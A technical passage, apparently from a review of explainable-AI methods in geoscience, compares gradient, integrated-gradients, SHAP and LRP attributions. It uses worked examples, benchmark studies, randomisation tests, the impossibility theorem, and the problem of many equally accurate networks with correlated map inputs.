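Sᵢ is the sensitivity of the prediction to xᵢ, or how fast the prediction changes when xᵢ changes slightly. If f is biomass in tonnes and xᵢ is a temperature, Sᵢ is in tonnes per degree, so it is not a share of the prediction. Papers often show both as the same kind of coloured map, however.

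An attribution has the units of the prediction itself. The quickest way to get one is to multiply the gradient by the input:

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f / ∂xᵢ

For a linear model with no constant term, this is exactly what each input adds to the prediction. For a curved function it can be badly wrong, because the slope at x may differ from the slope elsewhere. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path to x from a reference input x′:

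Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a computer moves all the inputs from x′ to x in small steps, records the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average by the total change in xᵢ. The results add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they divide the difference between the two predictions among the inputs.

SHAP divides up the same difference by switching inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time. The effect of switching xᵢ can depend on which inputs have already switched, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

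Aᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before xᵢ. With 20 inputs, there are more than half a million sets S for each input, so researchers use approximations for whole maps. One approximation, Deep SHAP, works backwards through small parts of the network.

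Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards. It starts with the prediction and divides it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the inputs:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) · Rₖ

Rₖ is the share already assigned to unit k, and zⱼₖ is the contribution to k from unit j in the layer below, which equals j's activation times the connecting weight. Suppose unit k has a share of 8 and the two units below it contributed 6 and −2, which add up to 4. Those units get 6/4 × 8 = 12 and −2/4 × 8 = −4. In a network of rectified linear units, this basic rule gives essentially the same map as input times gradient. A popular alternative, the α1β0 rule, counts only positive contributions, so the first unit gets all 8 and the second gets nothing.

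A small function shows how far these numbers can differ. Suppose a model predicts plant growth from rainfall r, in hundreds of millimetres, and a warmth index w:

f(r, w) = 10r − r² + 4w

Growth rises with rainfall up to 500 mm and then falls as the soil becomes waterlogged. At a site with r = 6 and w = 1, the prediction is 60 − 36 + 4 = 28.

| Method | Rainfall | Warmth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
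| Gradient | −2 | 4 | no meaning |
| Input times gradient | −12 | 4 | −8 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, reference r = 0, w = 0 | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, reference r = 5, w = 0 | −1 | 4 | 3 |

The gradient for rainfall is negative because slightly more rain would reduce growth. The attribution of 24 is positive because growth at the site is much higher than it would be with no rain. Both are correct. Input times gradient extends the slope at r = 6 in a straight line back to zero, which gives rainfall an attribution of −12 and makes the sum of the attributions far from the prediction.

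Integrated gradients and SHAP agree here because the function is additive. If growth also included a term rw², which equals 6 at this site, integrated gradients would give 2 of the 6 to rainfall and 4 to warmth, while SHAP would give 3 to each. The term needs both inputs, so there's no single correct way to split it.

### Choosing the reference input

The last two rows of the table differ only in the reference input, x′. Attributions depend on this choice even in a linear model, where the contribution of xᵢ is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Geoscientists seldom discussed the choice when *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) showed how much it matters.

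Their network received a map of annual average temperatures from one climate simulation and estimated the global mean temperature that greenhouse gases and other outside influences would produce without natural fluctuations. To do this well, it had to ignore patterns such as El Niño. They trained it on 70 simulations of 1850 to 2100 and tested it on ten more, with an average error of 0.068°C. From one simulated map of 2022, it predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction using four references.

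| Reference map | Prediction for the reference | Difference to explain | Where the largest shares fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

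The first map, which uses a reference of zero, shows why the Earth is not at freezing point, so it highlights the warm tropics. Someone who used that reference to study why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century would miss the contribution of the Himalayas. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference, so the differences between maps came from the reference, not the method.

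The second map also shows that an attribution can be misread even with a sensible reference. The Arctic had warmed a great deal since 1850–1880 but received almost no share of the difference. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there fluctuate too much from year to year to be a reliable guide to global warming. A small share therefore meant that the network made little use of a region, even if that region had warmed a lot.

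Input times gradient and most forms of LRP have a fixed reference of zero, which users can easily overlook. Zero may be an impossible state if the predictors are in their original units. Subtracting each predictor's mean makes zero the average state, which is often a more sensible reference. But Higgs and colleagues point out that even an average may be unrealistic. The straight path that integrated gradients follows from the reference to the input can also pass through unrealistic states, even when both ends are realistic. For a plant's range, a useful reference might be a real site nearby where the plant does not grow, because the attributions would then explain why the network predicts the plant at one site and not the other.

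### A benchmark with known contributions

An attribution map can be wrong even when the question behind it is clear. To measure such errors, researchers need a problem in which they know what every input contributes. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) built one that resembles predicting a region's climate from sea temperatures.

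They divided the oceans into 458 cells and generated a million artificial maps of how much warmer or colder each cell was than usual. Neighbouring cells had the same correlations as in real observations. They then calculated the quantity to predict as a sum with one term per cell:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each C is a line with up to five bends, and it passes through zero when the cell has its usual temperature. Relative to that temperature, the true contribution of cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ). If a cell's line has a slope of 1 up to half a degree above usual and a slope of 3 beyond that, then at one degree above usual the cell contributes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, but its gradient is 3.

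A network with six hidden layers learned the function from 900,000 maps and explained slightly over 99% of the variance in the other 100,000. A linear model explained 65%. The network had to be highly accurate for the test to be fair, because a method that correctly explained an inaccurate network would give attributions that differ from the true contributions.

For each test map, the team calculated the correlation between the attributions and the true contributions across the cells. It averaged about 0.8 for integrated gradients, input times gradient, the basic LRP rule, and a method that sets one cell at a time to zero and records the change. For the linear model, the average was about 0.55. The correlation was close to zero for the gradient, as expected from the definitions. A cell with a constant slope of 2 contributes +2 when it is a degree too warm and −2 when it is a degree too cold,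 but its gradient is 2 in both cases.

The α1β0 rule had a more serious fault. Each unit passes on its share in positive fractions, so every input's share has the same sign as the prediction. In one example, the rule gave the whole Atlantic a positive share, although the Atlantic had lowered the prediction. This happened only with the network; for a linear model, the rule correctly left out the cells with negative contributions. In a network, an input that lowers the prediction overall can still raise some units that increase it, and those units pass it a positive share.

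An average correlation of 0.8 means the best attributions shared about 64% of their variance with the ground truth. The team explains part of the gap by small differences between the network and the true function, which can remain even at 99% accuracy because the inputs are correlated. Real studies usually have far less data and lower accuracy, so 0.8 is probably optimistic for them.

### Convolutional networks

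The sea-temperature network had no convolutional layers. A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), trained a convolutional network to judge whether circular or square frames covered more of a 65-by-65-pixel image. The network was right more than 99% of the time. Relative to a blank image, each pixel in a square frame counts towards the answer "squares" and each pixel in a circular frame counts against it.

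The ranking of the methods changed, partly because gradients become noisier as networks get deeper, and so do the methods that rely on them. In the examples shown, integrated gradients, input times gradient and Deep SHAP had correlations with the truth of only about 0.5 to 0.6. A composite form of LRP, which uses the α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the others, reached 0.8 to 0.9. The α1β0 rule alone reached only 0.1 to 0.2.

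The team then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which changed the frames from 1 to 0 and the background from 0 to −1. They adjusted the constants in the first layer to keep every prediction the same. Input times gradient, most LRP rules and integrated gradients with a blank reference now gave the interior of the frames no share. This follows from their formulas, which multiply by the input or by its distance from zero. A change of units can have the same effect on a real map. Input times gradient gives no share to a cell at 0°C, but may give the same cell a large share if the temperature is in kelvin, where its value is 273.

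In a more realistic test, a deeper network counted atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of moist air, in simulated weather maps and was right 62% of the time. The gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients produced attribution maps too noisy to read, whereas composite LRP and Deep SHAP clearly highlighted winds near the two rivers in the example. However, nobody knows the true contributions here, and a clearer map is not necessarily more faithful. Composite LRP's maps are smooth partly because the method ignores negative contributions in the convolutional layers.

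Mamalakis and colleagues found no method that was best in every respect and recommend comparing several. That is reasonable, but agreement between methods is not evidence that they are right when they are nearly the same calculation, as basic LRP and input times gradient are on such networks.

Explanations also need to be compared with a baseline that doesn't use the network. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on networks that distinguished T shapes from L shapes on various backgrounds. They included an edge filter, which highlights sharp changes in an image, as a baseline. When the background varied smoothly and the shapes could appear anywhere, the filter located the shapes better than nearly all the attribution methods did. An attribution map that follows a coastline or a ridge may therefore show little more than where the input changes sharply.

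The benchmark counts only the pixels of the shapes as important, which is a stricter standard than faithfulness. A network may use a nearby background pixel to estimate the brightness behind a shape and subtract it. A faithful explanation would then highlight that pixel, which the benchmark would count as an error.

### Comparing explanations with known equations

The Lorenz-63 system described earlier is a different kind of test, because its three variables interact. Higgs and colleagues used its equations to calculate how a small disturbance (δx, δy, δz) grows:

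dδx/dt = 10(δy − δx)

dδy/dt = (28 − z)δx − δy − xδz

dδz/dt = yδx + xδy − (8/3)δz

To find how all three outputs respond to x, the team disturbed x alone and followed these equations for a quarter of a time unit. Repeating this for y and z gives a table of nine responses, which is the physical reference for the gradient. Multiplying each response by the current value of its input gives a reference for input times gradient and LRP. For integrated gradients and SHAP, the team averaged the responses along the path from the mean state and multiplied by the distance from that state. The team did not use the network in any of these calculations.

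Seven methods, compared at 500 states of the system, fell into three families: the gradient, the methods with a fixed zero reference (input times gradient and LRP), and the methods with a chosen reference (integrated gradients and SHAP). Each family agreed best with the physical reference built for it. For the two attribution families, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those in the matching reference, excluding the α1β0 rule. With a reference that did not match, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.33. A researcher who checks SHAP values against a physical sensitivity could therefore reject a good explanation because the two are defined differently.

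Signs were less informative. Attributions had the same sign as their own family's reference in 90–100% of cases, but they also had the same sign as the other family's reference in 65–76% of cases. An expert who checks only whether influences point in the right direction is therefore applying a weak test.

The explanations could be furthest from the physics where the forecasts were best. For six of the seven methods, the disagreement with the matching reference shrank as disturbances became more concentrated in one direction (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80), while the forecast error grew slightly (rank correlation of 0.23). Software calculates a network's gradient essentially exactly, so the gradient was a faithful explanation of the network, and its disagreement with the reference must have come from the network learning the wrong responses.

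### Tests that need no known answer

Even without known contributions or equations, researchers can test explanations against the network. In the most direct test, they delete the inputs that an attribution map ranks highest and measure how much the prediction or accuracy changes. If it changes more than after deleting low-ranked inputs, the network uses at least some of the top-ranked ones. Researchers also compare methods by how quickly accuracy falls as they delete more inputs. Mamalakis and colleagues object that even the best-scoring method may be far from correct, because nobody knows how fast accuracy would fall if the ranking were perfect.

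Deletion is also a particular problem with maps because every cell has some temperature or elevation, so deleting a value means replacing it with another. For example, replacing the elevation of a few mountain cells with the regional average might create a pit 1,500 metres deep, with the cold temperatures and thin soils of a summit at the bottom. The training data included no such place, so a large change in the network's prediction may be caused by the impossible landscape. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically coherent groups of inputs together instead, such as a whole weather system. A modeller could also swap in a complete patch from a similar real place.

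Another option is to retrain the network without the deleted inputs. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues in which a small subset of the inputs to a model of fine-particle pollution received about 80% of the total LRP share. A new network trained on this subset predicted about as well as the original. The subset was therefore enough for prediction, but the new network may use it differently from the old one, and the discarded inputs may have carried the same information.

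Randomisation tests check whether an explanation depends on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, introduced the best-known test. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer from the output down, and makes a new attribution map each time. In a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. If a method's map hardly changes, the original map was not evidence about the trained network. A second version compares the trained network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

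Some popular attribution methods failed tests that randomized a network's weights or training labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or the training data. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the outline of a handwritten 3 remained visible in the input-times-gradient map of a network trained on random labels, and LRP still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. Multiplying by the input copies the input's pattern into the explanation, so an input-times-gradient map made from elevation data may show the mountains even if the network didn't learn to use them.

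Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method could respond to every change in the weights and still give the wrong shares. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the rank correlation between integrated gradients maps from before and after randomisation fell to about zero as soon as the last layer had random weights. But it also notes that random weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier, which could account for some of the change. Shuffling labels has a further weakness for spatial data, because it removes the labels' autocorrelation. A stricter test would be to train the second network on a surrogate map of the target, made in one of the ways described in the previous section, because the network could then still learn to recognise locations.

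Robustness scores measure how much an explanation changes when the inputs change slightly. Higgs and colleagues, citing Bommer and colleagues (2024) on such scores, argue that low robustness is sometimes realistic. Between the two lobes of the Lorenz system, tiny differences determine where the state goes next, so a faithful explanation of a good forecast should change quickly there. A method that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect robustness score even though it explained nothing. It is therefore useful to check whether the explanation changes much more than the prediction does.

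### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In the plant-growth example, integrated gradients gave rainfall a share of 24, but another 100 mm of rain would reduce growth by 3. A positive share therefore doesn't imply that more rain would increase growth further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of inference fails in general.

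The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

It also assumes that inputs vary continuously around the case being explained, and that the reference includes values outside the small range where someone wants to know the model's behaviour. The models under consideration must also be flexible enough to continue any local behaviour outside that range with straight-line segments. Reasonably large networks of rectified linear units can do this.

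Under these conditions, there are always models with identical attributions but completely different behaviour near x. A rule that infers local behaviour from attributions alone, and has to work for every model in the class, therefore does no better than random guessing. With a single input, for example, the attribution must equal f(x) − f(x′), whatever the slope at x. Two models can have the same attribution even if one rises steeply at x and the other falls steeply there, as long as f(x) − f(x′) is the same for both.

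The theorem therefore rules out two common readings of SHAP values unless more is known about the model. A positive value does not establish that increasing the input would increase the prediction. Nor does a value of zero establish that the network ignores the input, so it is not sufficient reason to drop a predictor from a map.

The theorem describes worst cases, which training might rarely produce, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem does not show that the attributions divide f(x) − f(x′) incorrectly, and it does not apply to the gradient, which is reliable for very small changes.

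For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly with different inputs. A forester studying how a network responds to more rain can raise the rainfall over a whole valley by 5%, 10% and 20% and compare the predictions. This is slower than reading an attribution map and requires a precise question, but it measures the network's response directly. The altered maps must still be realistic, for the same reason as in deletion tests.

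### Methods designed for geographic data

Standard attribution methods treat location as one or two ordinary inputs, but several newer methods give it a separate role. Li's method, described earlier, treats latitude and longitude as a single input, for example. The most recent, *Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, November 2026), explains a model in two separate parts.

In the first part, the method replaces randomly selected predictors with their median values and leaves the coordinates unchanged. In the second, it moves randomly chosen areas to the centres of other areas and leaves their predictors unchanged. It does each 4,000 times, recording the model's average prediction each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to changes that disturb the inputs less. The coefficients from the second part, with their signs reversed, measure how much each area's location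 raises or lowers the average prediction.

Mohammadi and Aslansefat applied the method to crime in 168 areas of Hull, house prices in Seattle and ride-hailing trips in Chicago. On selections not used to fit them, the linear models explained 91–99% of the weighted variance in the average predictions when predictors changed, and 84–91% when locations changed. The linear models are therefore fairly faithful summaries of how the original models respond to these changes.

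The changes are often unrealistic. An area of Hull keeps its crime history and census figures but receives the coordinates of another part of the city, and a waterfront house in Seattle may be given inland coordinates. The coefficients also depend on how the researcher groups the locations, since a larger group has more influence on the average prediction.

For Hull, a crime expert had named the ten most relevant predictors and marked the areas most informative about crime. Seven of the method's top ten predictors were on the expert's list. Sixteen of its 20 most sensitive areas were among the 58 the expert had marked, compared with about seven expected by chance. Over all 168 areas, agreement was weak, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.85 for the predictors.

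Agreement with the expert doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model, because the expert was describing crime in Hull. The model's R² there was 0.895 with or without coordinates, so the map of location effects may reflect only an incidental use of coordinates, in which case its agreement with the expert would be partly accidental. Mohammadi and Aslansefat have so far tested the method only on boosted decision trees, and they leave tests with known responses to future work. Until someone does those tests, Geo-SMILE is best suited to finding places where a model depends on coordinates, which the modeller can then check by removing the coordinates and retraining.

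### From a synthetic test to an unknown process

Failures found in synthetic tests are more likely than successes to recur on real problems. The α1β0 rule loses the signs of contributions because of how it divides them, and input times gradient assigns no importance to inputs of zero because it multiplies by the input value. Neither fault depends on the sea temperatures or circles used in the tests, so someone mapping an unknown process can expect both.

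How well a method scores depends on the problem. Integrated gradients was among the best methods for sea temperatures but well behind composite LRP for circles and squares. Both benchmarks define the true attributions with additive functions, so neither tests how a method divides the effect of an interaction among the inputs. If an unknown process involves interactions, integrated gradients and SHAP may disagree even when both work as intended. For an additive model, the two must agree if they are calculated exactly and with the same reference, so a clear difference under those conditions shows that the network relies on interactions between inputs.

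A modeller can make a synthetic test more relevant by using the real predictor maps, sampling locations and network design, and inventing only the targets, each with a known rule. One rule might be additive, another might include an interaction, and a third might depend on how values are arranged around a site. The modeller should add noise until the network predicts the invented targets about as well as the real one, since attributions from a network with an R² of 0.5 will be much less reliable than those from one with an R² of 0.99.

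For the French plant network, one invented species might grow only on north-facing slopes within two kilometres of a river. If the attribution maps don't highlight slopes and rivers for that species, there is little reason to trust them for a real one. If they do, the method can recover at least one rule of this kind from these 77 layers and this pattern of records, though a real species may follow a rule that the test didn't include.

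## Comparing the explanations of equally accurate networks

Two networks trained on the same data from different random weights may predict equally well but use the inputs differently. An attribution method can then give a different map for each network at the same place, even if the method recovers invented rules. A modeller who trains a single network will miss the other possible explanations.

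### Why many networks fit the same data

Two such networks belong to the same Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name in 2001, and as *Can we Agree?* (2023) explains, it comes from a film by Akira Kurosawa that portrays one crime from four perspectives. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, give a formal definition, which in simplified notation is

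R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

F is the class of models considered, such as all networks of a certain design. L(f) is the expected loss of model f, plus any penalty for complexity, and ε is the highest loss a model can have and still count as good. Algorithms can list or approximate the set of good models for small decision trees and some other readable models. For deep networks, researchers usually train many times and treat the trained networks as a sample of the set.

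Spatial autocorrelation makes the set larger. Suppose the best linear model uses the temperatures x₁ and x₂ of two neighbouring cells, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ between them. Moving an amount δ of weight from the first cell to the second changes each prediction by δ(x₂ − x₁), which raises the expected squared error by

2δ²(1 − ρ)

If the modeller tolerates an increase of 0.01, δ can be at most 0.07 when the cells are uncorrelated, but 0.71 when ρ is 0.99. The correlation makes the set ten times wider in this direction, and a map with hundreds of cells has many such directions.

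Noise has a similar effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the existence of many good models to noise in the world. The predictors of a poorly understood process often leave much of the variation unexplained, so noise probably matters a lot in environmental mapping.

Most research on Rashomon sets uses tabular data or photographs, but hydrologists have long known the same problem, in which different models are about equally accurate, as equifinality. Chen, Mudd and Moulds (2025) trained networks to predict the flow of British rivers from terrain, land cover, soil and climate. The networks were similarly accurate but relied on different combinations of correlated inputs.

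### Three functions with the same predictions

*Using Grouped Features to Improve Explainable AI Results for Atmospheric AI Models* (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues) gives a simple example. The true function is y = 0.25x₁ + x₃ + x₄, and a fourth input, x₂, is always twice x₁. A network can therefore replace some or all of x₁ with x₂ without changing any prediction. The table shows three ways to do this and the resulting attributions when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4.

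| What the network computes from the pair | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.125x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.125x₁ + 0.0625x₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All three explanations are faithful, so a better attribution method would not remove the disagreement. More data could remove it only if they included cases where x₂ is not twice x₁. Someone who had trained only the second network would conclude that x₁ doesn't matter, although the true function contains x₁ and not x₂.

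In a linear model, the random initial weights determine which of these functions training finds. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ always moves twice as far as w₁, and 2w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. The weights stop changing when w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.25. Training therefore ends at w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 0 if 2w₁ − w₂ starts at 0.5, and at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.125 if it starts at −0.125.

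### An experiment with 360 networks

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured this effect using the sea-temperature benchmark described in the previous section, in which every cell's true contribution is known. Their maps had 460 ocean cells. They started from the observed correlations between cells and strengthened them in steps by mixing in a perfect correlation:

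new correlation = (1 − w) × old correlation + w

With w = 0.1, a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.37. A correlation of −0.3 weakens to −0.17, so the team checked that the correlations still became stronger overall. For each of nine strengths, they invented an additive function and generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps. They then trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights on each dataset, 360 in total (9 × 4 × 10).

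The team explained each network's predictions for 100 held-out maps, mainly with input times gradient and SHAP. They correlated each network's attributions with the true contributions and with the attributions from the other networks trained on the same data.

With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the attribution maps' average agreement with the truth. Average agreement rose at first, perhaps because similar neighbouring values made the task easier to learn. But its spread widened considerably, with a sharp increase at the sixth correlation strength, so an individual attribution map could be much worse than average when the inputs were strongly correlated.

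More training data raised the average and narrowed the spread. With a million maps, the attributions matched the truth closely at every strength of correlation. But few field studies have nearly that many samples. *Fit-for-Purpose* (2013), which compared models of where Dutch hoverflies live, found that the importance of each environmental variable varied more between runs in neural networks than in random forests or boosted trees. The variation in neural networks was often even greater when the sample was small.

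The wider spread could mean that the networks had learned different functions, or that the attribution methods had become less faithful. Krell and colleagues favour the first explanation. Scores that compare attributions with the effect of altering cells hardly changed as the correlation increased. The team also applied SHAP to whole blocks of cells and compared each block's value with the sum of the values for its individual cells. The two were nearly identical, but they should have differed if correlation within the blocks had distorted the SHAP values.

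This inference is reasonable for the benchmark, but the benchmark was an easy test of the methods. With a fixed reference input, SHAP gives each input of an additive function its correct share, however strongly the inputs are correlated, and a block's share is then the sum of its cells' shares. A network that has learned a nearly additive function will therefore pass both checks. The team acknowledges that its results may depend on the additive target and on the type of network, which had no convolutional layers.

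### Retraining as a check

The experiment also suggests a way to judge an attribution map without knowing the truth. The more similar the ten networks' attributions were for an input map, the closer they were to the true contributions, and the relationship was roughly linear. One would expect this if each network's attribution map were the truth plus an independent error. If each map has a correlation of r with the truth, any two maps then have a correlation of r² with each other. An average correlation of 0.64 between networks would therefore suggest a correlation of about 0.8 with the truth.

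A modeller can turn this into a procedure:

1. Decide how much worse than the best network another may be and still count as equally accurate, using a test that suits the purpose of the map.
2. Train at least ten networks from different random seeds and discard those that fall short.
3. Compare their predictions over the whole map, and mark the places where they disagree.
4. Explain the same places in every network, using the same method and reference input.
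5. Correlate the attribution maps for every pair of networks, and report only the patterns that recur.

The seeds should change the starting weights as well as the order of the training data. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on five standard datasets, none of them spatial, and varied one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than changing the data order did, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. On tabular data, they also generally had the least overlap in their most important inputs. The number of equally accurate networks therefore does not reliably indicate how much their explanations differ.

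Networks with similar overall scores can differ greatly in their local predictions, so it is important to compare those predictions. *Comparing Selections of Environmental Variables for Ecological Studies* (2016) found that habitat models that performed similarly could produce very different maps. Where two networks' predictions differ, their explanations should differ too.

The attribution method may add variation of its own. Krell and colleagues found that SHAP gave different results when repeated on the same network with 1,000 or 5,000 evaluations per map, and became stable only at 10,000. Running the method twice on one network will show whether this is a problem.

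Some agreement will also occur by chance. If the sign of a cell's attribution were random, at least nine of ten networks would agree on it with a probability of 22/1,024, or about 2%, which is about ten cells on a map of 460. Those cells could easily form a convincing patch, because neighbouring cells tend to receive similar attributions.

Averaging the networks doesn't settle which explanation is right. In the toy case, the third function is the average of the first two, and its equal shares are no more correct than theirs. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) makes the same point about Breiman's suggestion of combining many good models, noting that there may be many equally good combinations too.

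Retraining with new random seeds also leaves the data unchanged, so patterns that recur across the networks may still depend on a few unusual measurements. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) therefore measures a variable's importance across all good models and many resampled versions of the dataset. For clustered field data, the modeller should resample whole clusters rather than single plots.

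Explaining a single network can still be useful. If a forecasting office runs a network, its staff need to know what that network does, including any behavior that other networks don't share. But that unshared behavior is a poor basis for a hypothesis about the forest or the ocean.

### Grouping cells into blocks

In the toy case, the networks' attributions to x₁ and x₂ differed, but the pair's total was always 0.5. Similarly, on maps, if one network uses a cell and another uses its neighbour, their attributions will agree better once the modeller sums them within small blocks.

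Krell and colleagues tested square blocks of up to eight by eight cells on four of their ten networks. SHAP attributions correlated substantially better with the true contributions for two-by-two blocks than for single cells, and the gain tended to be larger when the inputs were more strongly correlated. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how to divide the contribution among cells within a small neighbourhood. They suggest blocks of two by two or three by three, but their grid was coarse, and a map with finer cells would probably need more cells per block.

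Blocks blur the location of an effect, and opposite contributions within a block cancel out, so +3 and −3 look the same as two zeros. Square blocks also cannot combine distant places whose climates vary together.

The reference input must also be realistic. The shares in the toy case assume a reference of zero for both inputs, which satisfies x₂ = 2x₁. With a reference of x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the pair would receive 0.5 in the first network and 0.375 in the second. The networks give the same output only where the relationship holds, so with an impossible reference, even the total for the whole group can differ between them.

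### FogNet and the choice of groups

*Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, 2023) found that grouping can also change the explanation of a single network. It studied FogNet, a convolutional network that forecasts fog at an airport on the Texas coast 24 hours ahead. The team divided FogNet's input, a stack of 384 layers of 32 by 32 cells, into five physical groups: wind; turbulence and humidity; the vertical profile of temperature and relative humidity; surface moisture and related conditions; and sea-surface temperature.

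To measure importance, they shuffled part of the input among 2,229 test cases and recorded how much the network's skill fell. They did this for small blocks within a layer, for whole layers, and for the five groups.

The results contradicted one another. The vertical profile seemed to contribute almost nothing when the team added up the importance of small blocks, but it accounted for about 20% of the network's skill when they shuffled the whole profile together. Surface moisture and related conditions went from the most important group to the least important.

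The team explains the profile by noting that the temperature at one height is a poor predictor of fog, but a rise in temperature with height is critical to fog formation. Shuffling a block at one height leaves most of the profile intact, so the network can still detect the rise, whereas shuffling all the heights together destroys that pattern. A near-zero score for small blocks and a high score for the group suggest that the network uses a large-scale pattern.

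Part of the difference could arise even without such a pattern. Suppose a network averages ten almost identical layers. Shuffling one layer changes the prediction by a tenth as much as shuffling all ten together, and so adds only a hundredth as much squared error. The importances of the ten layers, measured separately, then add up to a tenth of the group's importance. The block results were also noisy. Each run took 80 hours, and the maps from three runs had little similarity, although the ranking of the layers was fairly stable.

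Krell and colleagues advise modellers to compare several groupings and treat each as the answer to a different question. This seems right, as long as modellers state the grouping with every result. In FogNet, for example, no small block of the temperature profile mattered much by itself, although the profile as a whole was important.

The team also retrained FogNet without each group of inputs in turn. The groups then appeared about equally important, which suggests that a new network can partly replace a missing group with information from the others. Retraining without some inputs is useful alongside retraining from new seeds, because it can reveal accurate alternatives that the usual training would not find.

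### When the networks agree and are wrong

Ten networks of the same design share a training procedure, which can make them agree for reasons unrelated to the spatial process. In the toy case, the common practice of slightly penalizing large weights would pull the weights towards w₁ = 0.05 and w₂ = 0.1, wherever they started. Every network would then give x₁ a share of 0.1 and x₂ a share of 0.4, although the true shares are 0.5 and 0.

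The networks are also trained on the same data, so spatial confounding can cause the same error in all their attribution maps. Suppose the truth accounts for 50% of the variance in each map, an error common to all the networks for 40%, and an independent error for 10%. Two maps then have a correlation of 0.90. By the earlier rule, each map's correlation with the truth would be about 0.95, but it is actually √0.50, or about 0.71. The benchmark could not reveal this problem because its 460 inputs completely determined the target, with no variables missing.

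Donnelly and colleagues show that the same difficulty affects importance measured over an entire Rashomon set. In data on loan defaults, the share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance seemed clearly important when it was the only predictor. Once the team added other relevant variables, the range of its importance included zero.

Their remedy is to enlarge the Rashomon set by increasing ε. For each possible value of an unmeasured variable, some function of the measured predictors would be correct if the variable always had that value. If ε is large enough, the set contains all these functions, and the modeller can report a predictor's lowest and highest importance within it. The modeller has to choose ε by judging how much the missing variable matters.

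In the logging example from the section on predictors, steepness has no effect on biomass but has a correlation of 0.6 with freedom from logging, which does affect biomass. Suppose half the plots are free from logging (+1) and half are logged (−1). Among unlogged plots, the correct function of steepness is a constant 1. Its squared error over all plots is 2.2, so ε must be at least 2.2. A line through zero with slope s has a squared error of 1.2 − 1.2s + s², which is at most 2.2 for slopes from −0.57 to 1.77.

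This range includes the true slope of zero, whereas ten flexible networks trained on enough of these plots would all give a slope close to 0.6. But the range is too wide to be much use to a forester. Donnelly and colleagues obtained useful ranges in partly simulated tests, and good evidence that logging had removed little biomass would justify a smaller ε here, which would narrow the range.

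## Examining the features inside a network

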